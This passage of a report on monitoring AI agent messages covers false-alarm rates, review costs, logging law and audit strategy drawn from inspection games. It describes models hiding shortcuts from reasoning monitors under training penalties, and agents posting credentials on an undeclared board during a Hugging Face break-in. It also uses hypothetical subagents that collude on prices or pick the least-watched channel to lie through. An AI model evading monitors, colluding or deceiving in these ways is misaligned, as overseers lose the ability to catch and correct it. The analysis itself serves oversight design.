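Some checks also take far longer than the average. *Cost-Aware Hierarchical Multi-Agent Ransomware Detection and Family Attribution* (2026) describes a detector for malicious software that passed 31.1% of its 12,439 cases to a language model. The average decision time rose from 0.1 to 6.6 seconds, and the slowest 5% of decisions took about 23 seconds or more, up from 0.2. If each of Dana's eight texts had a 5% chance of such a wait, about a third of trips would have at least one. The language model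 doubled the cost of the analysis but raised the detector's F1 score, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are real, by only 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A company can avoid the delay by checking messages after delivery. That works for a note in the trip file, but it is too late to stop a payment.

### Ten million messages a day

Human review is the most expensive part of the system if people have to check every alarm. Suppose a company's agents send 10 million messages a day, of which 100 are harmful, and its monitor catches 90% of the harmful messages but also flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. That produces 90 real alarms and about 10,000 false ones a day, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. At five minutes per alarm, review takes about 840 hours a day, which is full-time work for 105 people.

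The monitor isn't bad. The trouble is that harmful messages are so rare. If *h* is the share of messages that are harmful, *r* the recall and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

*hr* / (*hr* + (1 − *h*)*f*).

Catching every harmful message would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 0.89% to 0.99%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.0009%, or one in 111,000 harmless messages.

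Existing monitors may not match the numbers in the example. Alfano and colleagues also tested single requests about cybersecurity. At the stricter of two settings, Kimi K3 flagged one of 750 harmless requests, or 0.13%, but caught 57.6% of the harmful ones. Their probe caught 67.6% but flagged 2% of the harmless ones. At that rate, the company with 10 million messages would get 200,000 false alarms a day. At the same setting, the probe flagged 0.09% of ordinary coding sessions, so a company can't assume that a false alarm rate measured on one kind of text will hold for another.

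False alarms also interrupt work. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per message, Dana's eight texts have a 0.8% chance of setting off at least one. A team of agents that exchanges 1,000 messages has a 63% chance, if the alarms are independent. If every alarm stopped the team until a person had looked at it, most long projects would stop at least once because of a false alarm. The reviewers would probably get careless too, since more than 99 alarms in 100 would be false. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session than early on.

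The calculation changes if "harmful" includes common faults. In AgentLeak, agents passed on private facts that the task didn't need in most two-agent runs. If 1% of the 10 million messages contained such facts, the same monitor would raise about 90,000 true alarms and 9,900 false ones. About 90% of the alarms would be real, but reviewing them all would take over 8,000 hours a day. Faults this common need an automatic fix, such as a filter that removes the private facts.

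### A second check

For rare faults, the company can have a slower, more careful model look at each alarm before a person does. This model could read Dana's original request and the subagent's search records along with the flagged message. Suppose it confirms 90% of the true alarms. The result then depends on how many of the false ones it lets through:

| Checks | Alarms for people | Real alarms | Share real | Review time per day | Harmful messages missed |
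|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor only | 10,090 | 90 | 0.9% | 841 hours | 10 |
| Second check passes 2% of false alarms | 281 | 81 | 29% | 23 hours | 19 |
| Second check passes 20% of false alarms | 2,081 | 81 | 4% | 173 hours | 19 |

In the best case, three people can do the work of 105. At Gemini 4's price in the network study, the second check would cost about $90 a day. The worse case is quite possible, because the harmless messages that the first monitor wrongly flags are the ones that look most harmful, and a similar model may make the same mistake. The second check also nearly doubles the number of harmful messages that get through. To make up for this, the company could set the first monitor to flag more messages, since a model would check the extra alarms before people do.

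*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes this kind of arrangement, in which a cheap probe runs first and a more expensive language model second. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* shows how much earlier filtering can reduce the language model's workload. In its test, 422,509 events a day produced 4,732 signals, which the system combined into 85 alerts for a language model. Another 21 signals were so severe that the system sent them on without using the model. Analysts received 42 to 47 alerts a day, of which only two or three were false. The calls to Gemini 4 cost $0.76 a day, while sending it every event would have cost about $3,800.

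A short list of alerts can still leave out real attacks. In another test in the same study, one method of combining signals had a recall of 62%, which fell to 58% when some records arrived late or got lost. Misses are also hard to measure by sampling. In the example with 10 million messages, the first monitor misses 10 harmful ones, so a random sample of 1,000 unflagged messages has about a 0.1% chance of including any of them. The company would learn more by planting harmful messages and counting how many the monitor catches, much as Anthropic did with dangerous commands.

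### Confidential messages

Whoever monitors agent messages can read them. The messages between Dana's hotel subagent and the hotel chain may contain her passport number, her employer's price limit and the name of a client whose plans are still secret. Every false alarm shows a reviewer a harmless message like these. Cutting the alarms from 10,090 to 281 therefore protects privacy and saves time.

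Storing the messages adds another risk, because an intruder who would otherwise have to break into many separate agents can find everything in one central log. At 10 million messages a day, a 30-day log holds 300 million messages, and a five-year log holds about 18 billion. Some messages may be dangerous in themselves. A complete copy of the OpenAI agents' message board would have included the working Hugging Face login credentials that one agent posted there.

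The people who run the log can misuse it too. *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan's summary of a 2024 paper for the research organisation GovAI, warns that they could use records of agents' activity for excessive surveillance or sell personal data. To limit this, Chan suggests collecting records only in high-stakes areas, such as finance and law, or keeping less detail. For example, a log could record that an agent used a certain tool but not what it sent or received.

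A record of that second kind would show that the hotel subagent submitted a booking form at 10:14. It would leave out the passport number, but also whether the form asked for a refundable room, and it would be little help to an auditor looking for an agreement on prices. As a compromise, a company could keep full messages for a few months and coarse records for longer. It could also replace names and passport numbers with placeholders before storing anything, and require two people to approve each search of the full text.

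### Training against a monitor

Developers can also make a monitor less useful by the way they use its results. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (getting a good score without doing the task properly) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results from a training run that applied a penalty to the model's reasoning. Over the course of training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. Google did not use the penalised run for any released model.

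Someone reading the reasoning could have found about 89% of the shortcuts at the start and about 64% at the end. If shortcuts also became 26% more common, the number that went unmentioned in the reasoning roughly quadrupled.

Training makes a model more likely to do whatever earns a higher score. When the score penalises writing about shortcuts, the model can avoid the penalty by giving up shortcuts or by no longer writing about them, and training rewards both equally. A monitor that only alerts a person has no effect on the score, so it doesn't push the model towards either. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported that penalising "bad thoughts" left most of the misbehaviour in place and made models hide their intent.

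Google's run concerned a model's reasoning, but the same could happen with messages between agents. If Dana's employer trained its orchestrator to avoid setting off alarms about price limits, the orchestrator might stop revealing them, or it might learn to reveal them in words the monitor doesn't detect. The safer course is to penalise the outcome, such as a hotel learning the limit, and leave the monitor out of the score. But that means giving up the monitor's alarms as ready-made training data. Alfano and colleagues want to find out whether their probe's scores could serve as a training signal, though they say it is unclear how well the probe would work if used this way.

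Keeping the monitor out of training doesn't guarantee that a model stays easy to monitor. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores, can make models better at controlling what their reasoning shows. Training on text written by other models can have the same effect.

### What it costs not to monitor

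These costs have to be compared with the harm that monitoring prevents. In the example with 10 million messages, suppose the first monitor is a small language model that costs $8,000 a day, and a reviewer costs $40 an hour. With the better of the two second checks, the company spends about $9,000 a day and catches 81 harmful messages, or about $110 per harmful message caught. Without a second check, it spends about $42,000 a day and catches 90, or about $460 each.

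If the typical harmful message wastes a €180 hotel room, and the alarm comes in time to prevent that, monitoring pays for itself only if it includes the second check. The figures leave out delays, the extra length of plain-language messages, and tasks that fail because a filter removed a fact an agent needed. They also assume that every harmful message does average damage, but one containing a stolen password could do more than thousands of wrong bookings. For the Hugging Face attack, the outside analysis alone used about $400,000 in model access, enough to pay for 44 days of this monitoring.

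A company that doesn't monitor its agents also learns less about them. According to *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, OpenAI turned the failures it saw in its model for long tasks into new tests and improved the safeguards before it restored access. Without monitoring, it might have found the same problems only after a release.

### When the agents belong to different companies

Sometimes one company can check a message most cheaply, but a different company loses money if nobody checks it. Dana's employer knows her price limit and passport number, so it can easily check whether its subagent is revealing them, and it has good reason to. The hotel chain knows its own cancellation terms and could easily check what its agent writes about them, but if the agent gets them wrong, Dana's employer pays for the room. The employer can look up the terms itself, at greater expense, or insist on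 a contract that holds the chain to whatever its agent promises, which would give the chain a reason to pay for the check.

Chan's proposals rely mainly on deployers, the companies that run agents for users, because they can usually see everything an agent receives and sends. People who run agents on their own hardware would have to do the monitoring and pay for it themselves, and some won't. Chan suggests that providers of tools and services could demand proof. A bank might require a digital signature identifying the agent, and other providers might accept only agents whose operators monitor them.

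Such demands would move some of the cost to the companies whose agents create the risk, but they could also shut out small companies. A large hotel chain can spread the price of a monitor over millions of bookings, while a family hotel with 20 rooms can't. If booking platforms accepted only agents from approved companies, the family hotel would have to rent an agent from one of them, even if a different agent suited it better.

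## What laws and company rules require today

Some AI laws protect the people who read or hear what an AI system produces. Others require logs and human oversight for risky uses, regardless of who receives the output. None of the EU and US laws below mentions messages between AI agents, although several can apply to them.

### What companies must tell people

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required companies that develop AI systems for direct contact with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. If Dana's hotel subagent writes to a clerk at a family hotel, its developer must make sure the clerk knows the sender is an AI, but this duty doesn't apply if the subagent sends the same message to a hotel chain's booking agent.

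Article 50 also requires developers to mark AI-generated text, images, sound and video so that software can recognise them as artificial. It lists a few exceptions, such as routine editing help, but none for text that only a machine reads. Read literally, the marking duty could cover some agent messages. A mark would show that an AI wrote the message, which the hotel chain probably knows already, but not whether the message is true.

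In the US, several states have passed laws on companion chatbots, which are built for an ongoing, human-like relationship with the user.

| State | In force from | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 5 November 2025 | Tell users that the companion isn't human, at the start and every three hours in a long session; respond to signs of suicidal thoughts |
| California | 1 January 2026 | Tell users it is an AI if they could mistake it for a person; have a procedure for preventing content about suicide; remind known minors every three hours to take a break |
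| Washington | 1 January 2027 | Similar disclosures, with extra protection for minors |

New York's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day from a company that breaks the law. In California, users who suffer harm can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Both laws exclude ordinary business tools, so neither would cover Dana's travel assistant.

Most of these duties concern what a user knows about the chatbot, not whether its answers are right. Dana's employer could tell her that an AI wrote her confirmation and still give her the wrong cancellation terms. The rules on suicide go further, because following them requires a company to look at what users and the chatbot write.

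### Logs and human oversight

The EU AI Act requires logging and human oversight for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes AI used in hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. These duties depend on what a system does, regardless of whether people or other agents read its messages. Booking a hotel isn't in that category, but if Dana's employer also used a team of agents to rank job applicants, that team would probably count as high-risk.

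These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. They also agreed to give developers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to start marking AI-generated content. The agreement did not postpone the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI.

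Once the high-risk duties apply, systems must record events automatically, and the companies that use them must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Claude Code's default of 30 days would be too short. The Act lists in detail what to record only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. For other systems, the log has to help people spot risks and follow how the system works. It would be hard to meet that requirement without logging an orchestrator's instruction to reject applicants with a gap in their CV, but the Act doesn't explicitly require the company to keep the instruction.

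High-risk systems must also allow people to oversee them effectively. Those people need to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias and be able to stop the system. The duty is to oversee the system as a whole, so a company could fulfil it by reviewing the final ranking of applicants without opening any messages between agents. That may be enough for some faults, but a reviewer who saw only the ranking might not notice that one subagent had removed everyone with a gap.

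California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, regulates developers of the most advanced models, including how they manage the risks of using those models internally. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Agents hiding their messages from a monitor might meet this definition, but an undeclared message board alone probably would not.

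General laws cover more of what agents send each other than these AI laws do. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, limits the use of personal data to what a purpose requires. An unnecessary passport number in a message to the hotel chain can break that rule even if no person reads it. EU competition law bans price agreements in any form, so if the three Munich hotels' agents agreed on a minimum price, the hotels could be liable. Tacit collusion is much harder to punish because companies can usually legally adapt to their competitors' public prices. Both laws give companies a reason to read agent messages, though neither requires it.

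### Guidance from Australia and Singapore

Governments have written about communication between agents mainly in guidance. The most detailed example is *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, prepared for the government and the Australian AI Safety Institute published in August 2026. Solomon's three kinds of encounter between agents come from this framework, which calls them tiers and suggests controls for each:

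| Tier | Who sets the rules | Example of a failure | Some suggested controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation | An error spreads through the team | Structured handoffs, a mix of models, saved states to return to |
| Federated governance | Several organisations, by agreement | Agents collude on prices | Structured handoffs, monitoring of messages and reasoning, automatic stops |
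| Open environments | Nobody | One agent poses as many | Narrow permissions, verified identities |

A structured handoff is a message in a fixed format, such as a booking form with a field for "refundable". *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends it in the first tier because a wrong statement can look valid in free text. In the second tier, the format also makes it harder for agents to negotiate a cartel.

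One case shows why the first tier needs controls even though a single organisation is in charge. In a public experiment, an agent invented a contact list and asked another agent to use it. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied that it held 93 contacts. The other agents took the file as proof that the list had existed and become corrupted. They all tried to recover it, although people repeatedly told them it had never existed. A required field for the list's source might have stopped the first message. It would have done less about the empty file, because the file wasn't a message.

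For the second tier, the framework suggests that organisations share monitoring data, because one hotel's records may not show that several hotels' prices move together. A neutral body would have to hold the data, because if the Munich hotels gave each other their agents' messages and reasoning, they would be sharing the information a cartel needs.

In open environments, a company can give its agents few permissions, or let them deal only with agents that meet the same voluntary standards. The second option depends on registers of agents' identities and reputations, which aren't yet widespread. Without them, a hotel's agent could invent ten satisfied guests to vouch for the hotel, and Dana's subagent couldn't tell that one owner controlled them all.

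The framework creates no legal duties. It makes no policy recommendations, and the Australian government says that publishing it does not commit the government to any course of action. Because the framework focuses on interactions between agents, it doesn't settle whether those interactions need stricter oversight than what AI says to people.

Australia's government agencies have firmer instructions. Under an addendum to the government's technical standard for AI, they "must" continuously monitor individual agents and how they interact with their environment. The monitoring "may include" interactions between agents, conflicts between them, and leaks or outdated entries in their memory. Agencies "should" also set up a central control tower that shows which agents are running and keeps an audit trail. An agency could therefore comply without reading agent messages if it monitored the agents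 another way. The addendum is still unusually direct in listing interactions between agents as something to monitor.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework is voluntary and covers four tasks: limiting an agent's risks in advance, making people accountable, adding technical controls, and helping users act responsibly. It advises companies to limit what agents can reach, decide which actions need a person's approval, and watch for automation bias in the people who approve them. If Dana's employer followed it, the company would ask her before paying for a non-refundable room, whichever agent had proposed it. How strict the check was would depend on the action, not on who had read the earlier messages.

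### Rules written for models

Some AI companies publish rules for how their models should behave. These rules deal with agent messages much more directly than the laws do.

The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 assigns authority by role. Claude can take instructions from an operator, which sets up a service, or from a user, and either can be a person or an AI. When Claude orchestrates subagents, it acts as their operator or user. It should treat the results they return, and messages from outside agents, as information, even when they contain instructions. If the hotel chain's reply contained "Confirm the non-refundable rate now", a hotel subagent running on Claude should treat this as evidence of what the chain wants, not as a command.

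Under the constitution, Claude should also test the messages it exchanges with other agents by considering whether the people it works for would approve of them if they fully understood them. A message meant to evade human oversight fails this test. Claude should neither follow such a message nor pass it on, and should report it to a person where it can. If an agent passes on an approval it has no authority to give, Claude should treat the message as a report that someone approved, not as the approval itself. So if the orchestrator told the hotel subagent that Dana had agreed to a non-refundable room, the subagent would have a reason to check before it paid.

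OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation, as it explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Under the new version, instructions are ordinarily the clearest sign of what people want, and the model has to stay within OpenAI's boundaries and under human oversight. So a message from another agent should count for less when it departs from what the people concerned want. The 2025 editions had a more specific rule that instructions in tool results and quoted text had no authority by default. The agents that broke into Hugging Face would have broken the rules in either version, because they put the board's plans ahead of what their user had authorised.

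Microsoft's draft code of conduct, released on 14 September 2026, also regulates the form of communication. It would require the company's AI to communicate in ways that people can understand (BNN Bloomberg, *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*, 2026), because "if humans can't understand it, humans can't oversee it" (quoted in Baronchelli, *Neuralese in plain English*, 2026). It would also forbid models to conceal their actions, obscure their communication or collude to evade oversight (Gibson, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, 2026). Subagents would have to work under limits at least as strict as those of the agent that delegates to them, and obey shutdown instructions.

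Anthropic's test and Microsoft's rule can give different results. Dana would approve of "MUC, 1 night, 180, soft" if someone explained it to her, so the instruction passes Anthropic's test, but it might break Microsoft's rule because an outsider couldn't understand it. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should also write clear instructions to other agents, but passing the test doesn't depend on this. A plain-language proposal to mislead Dana would fail Anthropic's test but satisfy a rule that only required readable text, though another part of Microsoft's draft forbids deception.

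For now, Microsoft's draft rule covers only the models that Microsoft develops itself, while many of its products run on other companies' models. The company invited public comments for six weeks and plans to use the final version to guide model development from 2027.

### Who has to follow which rule

Companies must follow the EU AI Act and the state laws. Regulators can fine those that don't, and in California users can sue. The Australian addendum is written for government agencies. Singapore's framework and the Gradient Institute's report are not legally binding.

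The constitution, the Model Spec and Microsoft's draft are addressed mainly to models, and companies put them into effect through training. Mor, Abend and colleagues note in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that the constitution is written primarily for Claude itself and covers the company's mainline, general-purpose models. In *Claude's Constitution and the trap of corporate AI ethics*, Belshaw quotes the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, who says the constitution can be enforced only through code and training, with no outside court. If Dana's subagent ignored the test for messages, she could not sue it for breaking the constitution, and the constitution does not require her employer to keep a log.

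A rule for the model can still work where a rule for the company can't. Dana's employer has no access to the messages inside the hotel chain's system, but if the chain's agents run on Claude, Anthropic's training affects those messages too. But training may fail, and then only a record or a monitor will show the failure. *AI Safety Can't Wait*, a later Microsoft safety report, calls for independent evidence of what agents do, Baronchelli reports, because a model's actions can differ from its statements.

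Lawfare notes that OpenAI publishes its Model Spec so that people can understand and discuss it, and a researcher can test a model against it. Testing messages inside a company's own systems would need more access. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, wants developers to disclose their models' capabilities to responsible third parties. But he told Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*, that the industry still has to find a neutral evaluator and agree on what that evaluator would do.

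### How US brokerages treat their messages

US brokerages have long had to check messages differently depending on who receives them. FINRA, the industry body that oversees brokerages, sets most of the rules on review.

| Message | Review |
|---|---|
| To more than 25 retail investors within 30 days | A qualified supervisor approves it before use, with some exceptions |
| To 25 or fewer retail investors within 30 days | The firm reviews messages according to risk, usually afterwards |
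| To institutions only | The firm can skip prior approval if it trains its staff and checks that they follow its procedures |
| Internal | The firm reviews messages on sensitive subjects, such as some of those between research analysts and other departments |

A separate rule from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, requires firms to keep messages about their business, including internal ones, for at least three years. In September 2022 the SEC fined 16 Wall Street firms more than $1.1 billion in total, largely because they had not kept texts in which staff discussed business on personal phones.

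A firm keeps nearly all of its business messages but has a supervisor read only some of them, and the same approach would suit messages between AI agents. The SEC's storage rule isn't expressly limited to messages that people write, so it may already cover some messages between a brokerage's own agents. The fines also show that a regulator can deal with undeclared channels by holding a firm responsible for business messages even when its staff choose a channel it can't see. A similar rule would have given OpenAI a stronger reason to act when its staff noticed the message board.

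The internal reviews are another useful precedent. Research analysts are supposed to judge a company's shares independently of the bankers who want its business, so messages between analysts and bankers deserve particular attention. The same is true of messages between an agent and the agent that checks its work.

The lighter treatment of institutions doesn't carry over to agents that receive messages. A pension fund has expert staff and its own money at stake, so it can be expected to question a broker's claims. A subagent may know far more about finance than a retail customer does, but it has neither of these safeguards, and models tend to accept claims that seem to come from a credible source or a tool.

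Prior approval by a person doesn't work for most AI output either. A supervisor can approve one advertisement for 10,000 customers, but a chatbot writes each customer a different answer. FINRA already exempts posts in interactive online forums from prior approval and lets firms supervise them like letters to a few customers. A chatbot's answers are more like those posts than like an advertisement, and messages between agents are even more numerous.

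The brokerage rules also rely on people having something to lose. A trader who knows the firm keeps every message may avoid proposing a cartel, because a regulator can end the trader's career. An agent has no career, so stored messages deter it only if its training has made it act as though they matter. Investigators can also ask a trader what an ambiguous message meant. By the time an auditor finds "soft" in a hotel instruction, the agent that wrote it may have finished its run, and a new copy of the model could only guess what the word meant.

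## How to divide a monitoring budget

A company that stores all its AI systems' messages still has to decide which ones to read closely. Suppose it has $40,000 a month for monitoring. It could divide the money by whether messages go to people or to other AI agents, or by what each message might lead to.

### What the next dollar prevents

The exposure of a stream of messages, *E*, is the harm it would do without a monitor:

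*E* = number of messages × chance of harm × size of harm × (1 − share caught anyway)

The share caught anyway is the share of errors that readers or later steps would stop without a monitor. Suppose Dana's employer sends its travellers 1,000 confirmations a month, 1% contain an error that costs €180, and travellers catch 30% of these errors in time. The exposure is 1,000 × 0.01 × €180 × 0.7, or €1,260. For the same trips, the agents send each other 7,000 messages. If 0.2% of those contain an equally expensive error and nothing else catches it, their exposure is €2,520. The agent messages have twice the total exposure of the confirmations, even though each is only a fifth as likely to contain an error.

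Monitoring finds the easiest cases first, so each further dollar achieves less. A simple way to describe this is to assume that every dollar removes the same fraction of the harm that is still undetected. After the company has spent *b* on a stream, the undetected harm is

*E* · e^(−*b*/*c*).

The number *c* measures how expensive harm is to find. Spending 0.69 × *c* halves the undetected harm, and spending *c* reduces it to 37% of its original level. Agent messages may well have a larger *c* than messages to people, because there are more of them and a monitor often needs the original request to judge them.

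The next dollar spent on a stream prevents harm of (*E*/*c*) · e^(−*b*/*c*). Suppose it would prevent $2 of harm in human-facing output and $1 in agent messages. Moving a dollar from agent messages to human-facing output would then prevent $1 more harm in total. The company can keep gaining in this way until the next dollar prevents equal harm in both streams, and at that point total harm is at its lowest:

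(*E*₁/*c*₁) · e^(−*b*₁/*c*₁) = (*E*₂/*c*₂) · e^(−*b*₂/*c*₂).

For a total budget *B*, this gives

*b*₁ = *c*₁ · (*B* + *c*₂ · ln(*E*₁*c*₂ / *E*₂*c*₁)) / (*c*₁ + *c*₂).

If the result is negative, stream 1 should get nothing, and if it exceeds *B*, stream 1 should get everything.

### Three ways to split $40,000

The numbers in this example are illustrative, and amounts are in thousands of dollars a month. The budget is 40. Each stream would do harm of 100 if nobody checked it. Harm is twice as expensive to find in agent messages (*c* = 20) as in human-facing output (*c* = 10).

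| What catches harm without a monitor | Exposure: human-facing | Exposure: agent messages | Spend on human-facing | Spend on agent messages | Undetected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People catch 30% | 70 | 100 | 15.6 | 24.4 | 44.2 |
| People catch 80% | 20 | 100 | 7.2 | 32.8 | 29.1 |
| People catch 30%, later checks catch 60% of agent harm | 70 | 40 | 21.7 | 18.3 | 24.0 |

When people catch 30%, the condition is 7 · e^(−*b*₁/10) = 5 · e^(−*b*₂/20). Taking logarithms gives *b*₁/10 − *b*₂/20 = ln 1.4, or 0.336. Substituting 40 − *b*₁ for *b*₂ gives 0.15 · *b*₁ = 2.336, so *b*₁ is 15.6. At that split, the next dollar prevents $1.47 of harm in either stream.

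In the last row, human-facing output gets the larger share of the budget even though people still miss 70% of the errors in it. An orchestrator that compares its subagents' reports, a booking form with a required field, or a limit on payments can catch harm even when no person reads the agents' messages. Arguing for stricter oversight of those messages only because no person reads them overlooks these checks.

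How well people check also has little effect on the split within the range found in the experiments with planted errors. People caught between about one in seven and a little under half of those errors, and over that range the amount for human-facing output falls only from about 17 to 14. A much better reader, like the one who catches 80%, would change the split substantially.

The split also depends on the size of the budget. With the inputs in the first row, human-facing output should get all of the first $3,400, because harm there is cheaper to find. Two-thirds of every dollar after that should go to agent messages, which get the larger share of the total once the budget passes about $13,500. So a small company could be right to monitor human-facing output more strictly, while a large company with the same risks could be right to be stricter about agent messages.

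The company should stop spending when the next dollar prevents less than a dollar of harm. In the first row, that happens at a budget of about $51,600, so $40,000 is too little. In the last row, it happens at about $33,300, so the company should leave some of the $40,000 unspent.

These figures are calculated separately for the two streams, but a monitor that corrects the hotel instruction also prevents a wrong confirmation. Where such errors are common, the company should spend more on agent messages than the formula gives.

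### Senders that choose their channel

At the best split in the first row, undetected harm is 14.7 in human-facing output and 29.5 in agent messages. This difference is fine for accidental errors, because shifting more of the budget to agent messages would add more undetected harm in human-facing output than it would remove from agent messages. But an agent trying to get something past the monitor can exploit the difference.

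Suppose a hotel subagent wants to finish quickly and is willing to lie about a non-refundable room. It can tell the orchestrator that the room is refundable, or it can tell Dana. If both lies do equal harm, the one to Dana has a 14.7% chance of getting through and the one to the orchestrator a 29.5% chance, so the subagent will lie to the orchestrator. The company should then move money to agent messages until both lies are equally likely to succeed:

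0.7 · e^(−*b*₁/10) = e^(−*b*₂/20).

This gives $11,000 for human-facing output and $29,000 for agent messages, and a lie in either channel gets through 23.4% of the time. If one channel were more attractive than the other, every deliberate sender would use it, and the company could reduce the harm by moving money there. So the company should equalise the harm that a deliberate sender can expect to cause through each channel. For accidental errors, it should instead equalise the harm that the next dollar prevents in each.

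Economists and mathematicians study such problems as inspection games, in which an inspector with limited resources faces someone who may break the rules. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces these games to work on arms control in the 1960s and describes later uses in accounting and environmental surveillance.

These games show why the company has to check at random. Suppose an auditor can read only one of the two channels closely each day. Solan and Zhao (2017), in *Optimal Dynamic Inspection*, analyse a similar problem, in which an inspector can check at most one of two possible violators in each period. If the auditor always reads the agent messages, the subagent lies to Dana and succeeds 70% of the time. If the auditor always reads the output for people, the subagent lies to the orchestrator and always succeeds. If the auditor alternates, the subagent waits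 for a day when the auditor is reading the other channel. For any fixed plan, the subagent has a response that would make the auditor prefer a different plan.

So the auditor should choose at random each day which channel to read, picking agent messages with probability *p*. A lie to the orchestrator succeeds if the auditor is reading the other channel, which happens with probability 1 − *p*. A lie to Dana succeeds if the auditor is reading agent messages and Dana doesn't notice the lie, which happens with probability 0.7*p*. The two are equal when *p* is 1/1.7, or about 59%, and either lie then succeeds about 41% of the time. If *p* were higher, the subagent would lie to Dana, and if it were lower, to the orchestrator. Either way, it would succeed more often.

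### Penalties and timing

The sender's penalty for being caught also matters. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, works this out for ticket checks on public transport in Munich. A passenger who never buys a ticket pays, on average, the fine multiplied by the chance of a check. With a fare of €3 and a fine of €60, this equals the fare when inspectors check 5% of passengers. If they checked far fewer, nobody would buy a ticket, and if they checked far more, everyone would buy one and there would be no fines to cover the inspectors' wages.

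In 1997 Munich's treasurer complained that ticket inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. They checked roughly as often as the formula recommends, but Avenhaus suggests that the checks weren't purely random, because regular fare dodgers recognised the inspectors in time. Agents could likewise anticipate a monitor that always reads the last message of a task.

Penalties deter an AI agent only if it has something to lose. In a model of arms control, Avenhaus shows that a state keeps to a treaty if the chance of detection is greater than gain/(gain + sanction), where the gain is what it gets from an undetected violation. In the example with a 23.4% chance of success, the 76.6% chance of detection would deter a sender that stands to lose at least 31% as much as it could gain. A sender with less to lose wouldn't be deterred, so the monitor would have to catch it.

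Harsher penalties also tempt the inspector to check less. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) applies this "paradox of penalties" to AI systems that solve problems and the systems that audit them. In theory, a larger penalty for the solver lowers the audit rate but does not change the solver's behaviour. In laboratory experiments with people, inspectors did check less when penalties rose, but offenders responded more than the theory predicts. A company that increases the penalties for its agents should therefore not assume that it can check them less.

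Timing matters if the sender can see when a check takes place. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) gives a formula for spreading a limited number of inspections over a longer period. Suppose the auditor can do only one thorough audit in five days, and the sender would lose as much from a caught violation as it would gain from a successful one. The auditor should then audit with probability 1/6 on the first day. If there has been no audit yet, the probability rises to 1/5 on the second day, 1/4 on the third, 1/3 on the fourth and 1 on the last. Overall, the audit has a one in six chance of falling on each of the first four days and a one in three chance of falling on the fifth.

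The last day gets more because an early audit leaves the remaining days without one. A sender that has seen the audit can then break the rules without being caught, and in this example it can expect about two-thirds of the gain from an unpunished violation. A company can avoid some of this loss by hiding from its agents whether it has already used its audits.

An overseer can tell the agents how often it audits without revealing when. Von Stengel finds that an inspector does better by publicly committing to a random schedule, because the other side then obeys the rules as long as the inspector has inspections left.

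The company also shouldn't leave any place completely unchecked. *Network Inspection for Detecting Strategic Attacks* (2017) considers a defender who places a few detectors at random in a network. If the detectors never covered some parts of the network, the attacker would always target those parts, so the defender would do better to move some detectors there. For Dana's employer, such a part might be a shared list of hotel codes.

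These results rest on strong assumptions. In von Stengel's model, an inspection always detects a violation, whereas AI monitors often miss one. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) derives audit rules for senders that may lie, but leaves noisy or partial checks as an open problem. Many faults in agent messages are also accidents, such as leaving out the word "refundable". A company can therefore spend most of its budget where the next dollar would prevent the most harm, as long as it keeps some random checks everywhere.

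### Layers of monitoring

Reading everything closely is too expensive, but a company can build random checks into layered monitoring. A cheap first screen flags some texts, a stronger model reads those and a random sample of the rest, and people see only a few cases. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes how Anthropic and OpenAI monitor the agents they use themselves. The monitors are offline, meaning they read transcripts of an agent's work after the agent has acted. Human reviewers then decide whether the flagged activity is concerning and what to do about it.

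Very little of this activity reaches a person. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, and that people review about 50 of those flagged, or one in 2,000. OpenAI's figures are similar. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI's system scanned tens of millions of coding transcripts in five months and produced about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them from the company's own deliberate tests. No real conversation triggered an alert at the highest severity level.

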